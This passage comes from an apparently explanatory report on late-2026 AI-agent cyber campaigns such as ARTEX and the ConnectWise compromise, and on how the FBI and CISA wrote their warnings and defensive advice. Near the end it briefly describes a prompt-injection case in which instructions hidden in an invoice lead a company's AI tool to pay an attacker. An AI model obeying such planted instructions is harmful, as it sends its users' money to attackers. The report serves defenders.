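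The two warnings that drew most attention to frontier models correctly predicted the year but missed the main route of attack, which the Vapor Panda campaign illustrates. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group ran the free ARTEX framework on a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike traced attacks from one controller to targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. The attackers got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. One batch of targets comprised 19 US organisations in fields including defence and nuclear energy.

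Vehent (2026) made the same point in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* about the first ARTEX campaigns, which combined open-source software with mid-range downloadable models and well-known techniques. Exceptions included the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks, who had reportedly used Claude Code.

Officials could have foreseen this route, since the NCSC had described much of it in 2025. In June, CyberScoop reported that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones already had the capabilities that had led the administration to restrict exports of Fable 5. On 25 August, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started handing routine work to AI.

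A mistake about the likely source of an attack can matter even when the overall forecast is good. Suppose an analyst in March 2026 had estimated a 10% chance of a large AI-run attack using a frontier model and a 40% chance of one using a free tool that runs on cheap models. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be 46%. Completely blocking attacks that use frontier models would lower it only to 40%, while blocking those that use the free tool would lower it to 10%. An official who heard only the combined figure, along with a warning about Mythos, might put most of the effort into the smaller risk.

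Attackers may also combine the two routes. Downloadable models have recently trailed the best closed ones by several months, so attackers could eventually run a model as capable as the first Mythos inside a free framework. The March warning would then have been right about the ability that mattered, but wrong about the year and about whose model attackers would use.

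## Writing a warning that people can act on

An accurate warning can still be of little use if it doesn't tell organisations whether they are at risk, what to look for and what to change first. The officials drafting it must also decide when to publish it and how much to reveal, knowing that attackers will read it too.

The FBI and CISA made different choices in their three warnings of late 2026.

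| What they revealed | FBI FLASH, 13 November | CISA alert, 30 November | FBI announcement, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | ARTEX, with its developer's username | Five frameworks | ARTEX, as one example |
| Victims | ConnectWise by name, South Korean institutions as a group | Types of organisation | Sectors |
| Attackers | No names in the summary | No names | No names |
| Numbers | Figures for two campaigns | "Numerous" incidents | No count of incidents |
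| Technical signs | Methods at each stage of an intrusion | General signs, such as bursts of activity | 102 network addresses and some signs of ARTEX |

### When to publish

An early warning can reach organisations before the attackers do, but officials know less then and are more likely to get something wrong. Waiting lets investigators watch the attackers without alerting them and gives victims time to fix the flaw, but it leaves other organisations exposed to an attack they could have prepared for.

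Delaying the warning about ARTEX probably protected few secrets. Microsoft's findings on Storm-0940 had been public for 23 days when the FBI issued its FLASH, and attackers had been using the tool since at least August. The FLASH mainly helped the warning reach more organizations, such as small utilities that never look at Microsoft's security blog but may read a notice from the FBI.

Agencies can also publish in stages. The colour code used to mark the FLASH as free to share also has a stricter label, TLP:AMBER, which limits sharing to the recipient's organisation and its clients. Officials could send likely targets a restricted notice within days and release a public version once they had checked the details. But organisations that officials overlooked would learn nothing until the public version came out.

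### Naming the tool

A security team that knows the name ARTEX can search old logs for its traces and look up what companies have published about it. With only a general warning about "automated attacks", the team would not know what to look for.

The drawback is that a warning also publicizes the tool. In the FLASH, the FBI told readers that ARTEX was still available in copies and a commercial edition, and explained why attackers preferred certain AI models. Companies that host those models can use this information, but so can beginners choosing what to run. The FLASH probably did little to spread ARTEX, though, because around a thousand new consoles a week were already appearing more than a month before it came out, according to Intezer's data.

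CISA may have taken a greater risk by listing five frameworks, since some had probably received much less press coverage than ARTEX. The list discourages defenders from preparing for only one tool. But CISA didn't describe signs specific to any of the five, so defenders have to follow the alert's links to get much practical use from the names. In December the FBI made the same point about the variety of tools without naming more of them.

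### Naming victims and attackers

Naming a victim makes most sense when other people need the name to protect themselves. ConnectWise's customers had to keep its applications disabled, which they couldn't do without knowing whose applications they were. After a breach at a town hall, though, other towns can protect themselves without knowing which town it was.

Naming victims can also hinder later investigations. Organisations may delay calling the FBI if they expect to appear in its next notice, and a named victim may attract more attackers before it repairs the damage. But people whose records a federal department holds have a reasonable interest in knowing that someone broke in. The FBI and CISA could partly meet that interest by naming the department after it has recovered.

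Naming an attacker can help organisations judge whether they are likely targets. A defence contractor, for example, would want to know that a group with links to a foreign government was using ARTEX. But naming the group could reveal how intelligence agencies identified it, or cause a diplomatic dispute if the name is wrong. The name makes little difference to most defenders, because a company with an exposed supplier portal should secure it whoever might attack.

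### The change to the ConnectWise figure

Numbers help readers judge the scale of a threat only if the warning makes clear what was counted. In an archived copy of the 13 November FLASH, the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Six days later, the local news site Hays Post published a version of the FBI's text in which the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" the same number of tenants.

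The two texts differ, and the FBI very probably made the change. Hays Post credited the article to the FBI, and the rest of the summary matches the archived copy except for some missing reference numbers. A news site reprinting a notice would have little reason to rewrite one technical phrase. Hays Post did not mention a correction.

The mistake may have started with the word "reach", which could mean getting into a tenant or only sending it a request. According to Kapko, Microsoft wrote on 21 October that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants. Tom's Hardware took the cautious meaning and referred to attempted sign-ins in the headline of *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The FBI, which cited Microsoft for the figure, apparently took the word to mean getting in three weeks later.

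The difference affects what customers should do. A customer who reads that attackers had access should assume a break-in, replace credentials and perhaps hire investigators, while one who reads about attempted sign-ins should first check whether any succeeded. The original wording also made the campaign look several times larger than the public evidence supports, since Huntress had seen what appeared to be break-ins at just over 300 tenants.

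An unmarked correction leaves the old claim in circulation. Todd had repeated it on 17 November, and anyone who saved the first version of the FLASH still has that wording. The FBI's December announcement refers readers to the FLASH without mentioning a correction. A dated note at the top of the corrected FLASH would have shown people what to fix in their own reports.

The new wording could also mislead readers into thinking that every attempt failed. Microsoft had found agents changing credentials and privileged roles in some customers' tenants, though it cautioned that even a successful sign-in didn't prove data theft. A fuller version might read: "Attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. They succeeded in some, but the number is unknown."

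### Choosing technical signs

Technical signs of an attack let an organisation check its own systems, but attackers can change them after reading the warning. Network addresses and labels such as "artex" are the easiest to change. Habits such as testing every newly found password within seconds are harder to search for, but also harder for attackers to give up, because they are part of what makes an agent useful.

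The FBI told organisations to check each of the 102 IP addresses in its December announcement against current information before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses. Without that check, the parcel company might block a shop that now books deliveries from an IP address an attacker once used.

The list is more useful for searching old records. If the parcel company finds an October sign-in to an administrator's account from one of the addresses, it should investigate even if the address now belongs to somebody harmless. But the FBI gave no dates for individual addresses, so the company can't tell whether the sign-in came before, during or after the attacker's use of that address. The list would be considerably better if it included the dates investigators first and last saw each address in use, but those dates would also show attackers when investigators had noticed them.

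Precise signs also save time for unaffected organisations. Burke (2026), in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*, described how Progressive Computing, which manages other firms' IT, assumed on 16 October that the ConnectWise breach might affect it. Its staff took several hours to establish that it didn't. Huntress helped by telling them that one customer had a related product, which was already disabled and wasn't the affected application.

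If 5,000 unaffected companies each spent four hours on such a check, it would take 20,000 working hours in total. If the warning included an exact identifier that cut the check to 15 minutes, the total would be 1,250 hours. Todd reports that the FBI told ConnectWise customers to search by application ID instead of the name on the screen. That detail helps defenders a lot and tells attackers very little, since they already knew which applications they were using.

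### The defensive advice

Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, summarised CISA's advice as the same protections with more urgency.

The simplest measure is to take systems off the internet. An agent outside the network can't directly attack a supplier portal it can't reach, whatever flaws the portal has. A company first has to know which systems it has, so the FBI recommends an inventory that includes old services and applications built by separate business units. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck told Todd that each system should also have a named owner, because otherwise nobody is responsible for fixing it.

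#### Patching by risk

Organisations often have more security updates waiting than they can safely install at once. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. It combines two earlier directives, one on internet-facing systems and one on flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

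HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria for setting priorities:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers are known to have exploited
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack would give them

The shortest deadline is three days. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026) reports that CISA expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* adds that CISA was responding to the growing number of flaws people find with AI.

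Imagine that an agency has two security flaws to fix. The first could give an attacker complete control of a test machine that has no internet connection, and no attacker is known to have exploited it. The second gives less control, but it affects a public benefits website, and attackers are already exploiting it automatically. Under the directive's criteria, the agency would normally fix the website first, while a team that looked only at the potential damage would start with the test machine.

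The automation criterion may become less useful as agents improve. If agents can automate attacks on almost any flaw, the criterion will no longer separate urgent updates from the rest, and agencies will have to rely more on the other three.

Deferring lower-risk flaws also carries a risk. The FBI says AI-run attacks quickly combine several small misconfigurations to gain an administrator's rights. At the parcel company, a supplier portal might reveal staff usernames, one employee might have a weak password, and that employee's account might give access to a folder containing an administrator's password. Each problem looks minor by itself. The FBI therefore advises organisations to fix weaknesses that lie on a path to important systems before working down a general list of severity ratings. Removing the password from the folder would break this path even if the other two problems remained.

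No security update would fix that folder. Hogue-Spears made a similar point about passwords that a company's own programmers leave in its code: "no vendor ships a patch for it".

Other organisations can follow the directive voluntarily. A CISA official named Butera told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that CISA encourages these organisations to treat its directives as best practice. A city council, for example, could adopt the three-day deadline.

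#### Stronger sign-in and separate networks

CISA recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine website. Organisations also have to switch off older sign-in methods, which may accept a password alone, letting an AI agent bypass the key.

This would not have stopped the ConnectWise attackers, who signed in as applications. The FBI recommends replacing the permanent credentials that software uses with temporary ones that allow only a specific task. A credential that expires after an hour is worthless to somebody who buys it a week later, but an agent that steals it and uses it within seconds gets almost the full hour. Narrow permissions therefore matter more than the expiry time against fast attackers.

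Separating networks limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. If the parcel company's tracking website can look up delivery times but can't connect to payroll, an agent that takes over the website has to find another route to the payroll records. The company has to find out which connections its staff need, since a barrier in the wrong place would interrupt their work.

### Automatic containment

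Containment means stopping an intrusion from spreading, for instance by cancelling a stolen credential or disconnecting a computer. CISA advises organisations to choose staff who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions", while the FBI recommends that software carry out the main actions automatically and that staff review them afterwards.

In the earlier example, the parcel company took 100 minutes to disconnect its database, including 60 spent discussing it with a manager. Under CISA's approach, the analyst could skip the discussion and disconnect the database at 14:40. That would be in time to stop the agent working four times as fast as a person, which finished at 15:30, but only the automatic response would be fast enough to stop the one that finished at 14:12.

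#### The risk to healthy systems

Software that acts without waiting for a person will sometimes shut down a healthy system. Suppose the parcel company gets 75 serious alarms a year, and two are real intrusions that would each cost it $1 million. A person would respond too late to prevent the loss. Acting on every alarm would save an average of about $26,700 per alarm.

Disconnecting one employee's laptop by mistake costs about $100 in lost work, so the company should do that automatically. Disconnecting the delivery database costs $50,000. Since 73 of the 75 alarms are false, automatic disconnection would waste an average of about $48,700 per alarm, which is more than it saves. The company should wait for stronger evidence before it lets software disconnect the database. Automatic disconnection would start to pay for itself once about one alarm in 20 was real.

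Attackers can also set off automatic defences on purpose. Many sign-in systems lock an account after repeated wrong passwords, as happened when Storm-0940 was guessing passwords in October. The lockouts helped stop the guessing, but they may also have locked out some of the accounts' owners. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a hospital could try to trigger a much larger shutdown without breaking in.

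Recovery can take far longer than the shutdown. ConnectWise closed three services to thousands of IT providers in October, and four days later it was still working to restore them. Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*, reported that providers would need five to ten minutes to reconnect each customer's tenant. A provider with 200 tenants would therefore need 17 to 33 hours. ConnectWise shut the services down because of a real breach, but a mistaken shutdown could have been just as hard to reverse.

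These are reasons to prefer automatic actions that are small and easy to undo, such as suspending one account for 15 minutes. An attacker can hide instructions in an invoice, and a company's own AI tool might read it and pay the attacker. A payment is much harder to recover than a suspended account is to restore, which helps explain why the FBI advises that any tool reading such material should be unable to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

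### How to read a warning

Readers can check the main claims in a warning with four questions:

1. Was it observed or predicted? "Attackers stole" reports an event, while "attackers can steal" describes a possibility.
2. Was it an attempt or a compromise? "Targeted" can mean either.
3. Is the evidence the agency's own or borrowed? Two warnings that cite the same company may rest on one set of observations.
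4. What is the comparison? "Faster" and "more frequent" mean little without an earlier period or another group of attacks to compare with.

In its November alert, CISA wrote that it had observed attackers using agentic frameworks "to increase the speed and scale of intrusions relative to traditional offensive cyber campaigns".

In this sentence, CISA reports that it observed attackers using the frameworks. Read strictly, the increase is the attackers' goal, although CISA states later in the alert that the frameworks do make attacks faster and more numerous. "Intrusions" suggests that attackers got in, but CISA later explains scale in terms of the number of organisations targeted, which could include many failed attempts.

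At least part of the evidence is CISA's own, since the agency responded to incidents itself. CISA says the new attacks are faster than traditional ones but gives no figures, so they could be twice as fast or 50 times as fast. The manager of a water company could reasonably cite CISA's statement as a reason to rehearse an emergency disconnection this month, but not as evidence of how much more likely a break-in had become.
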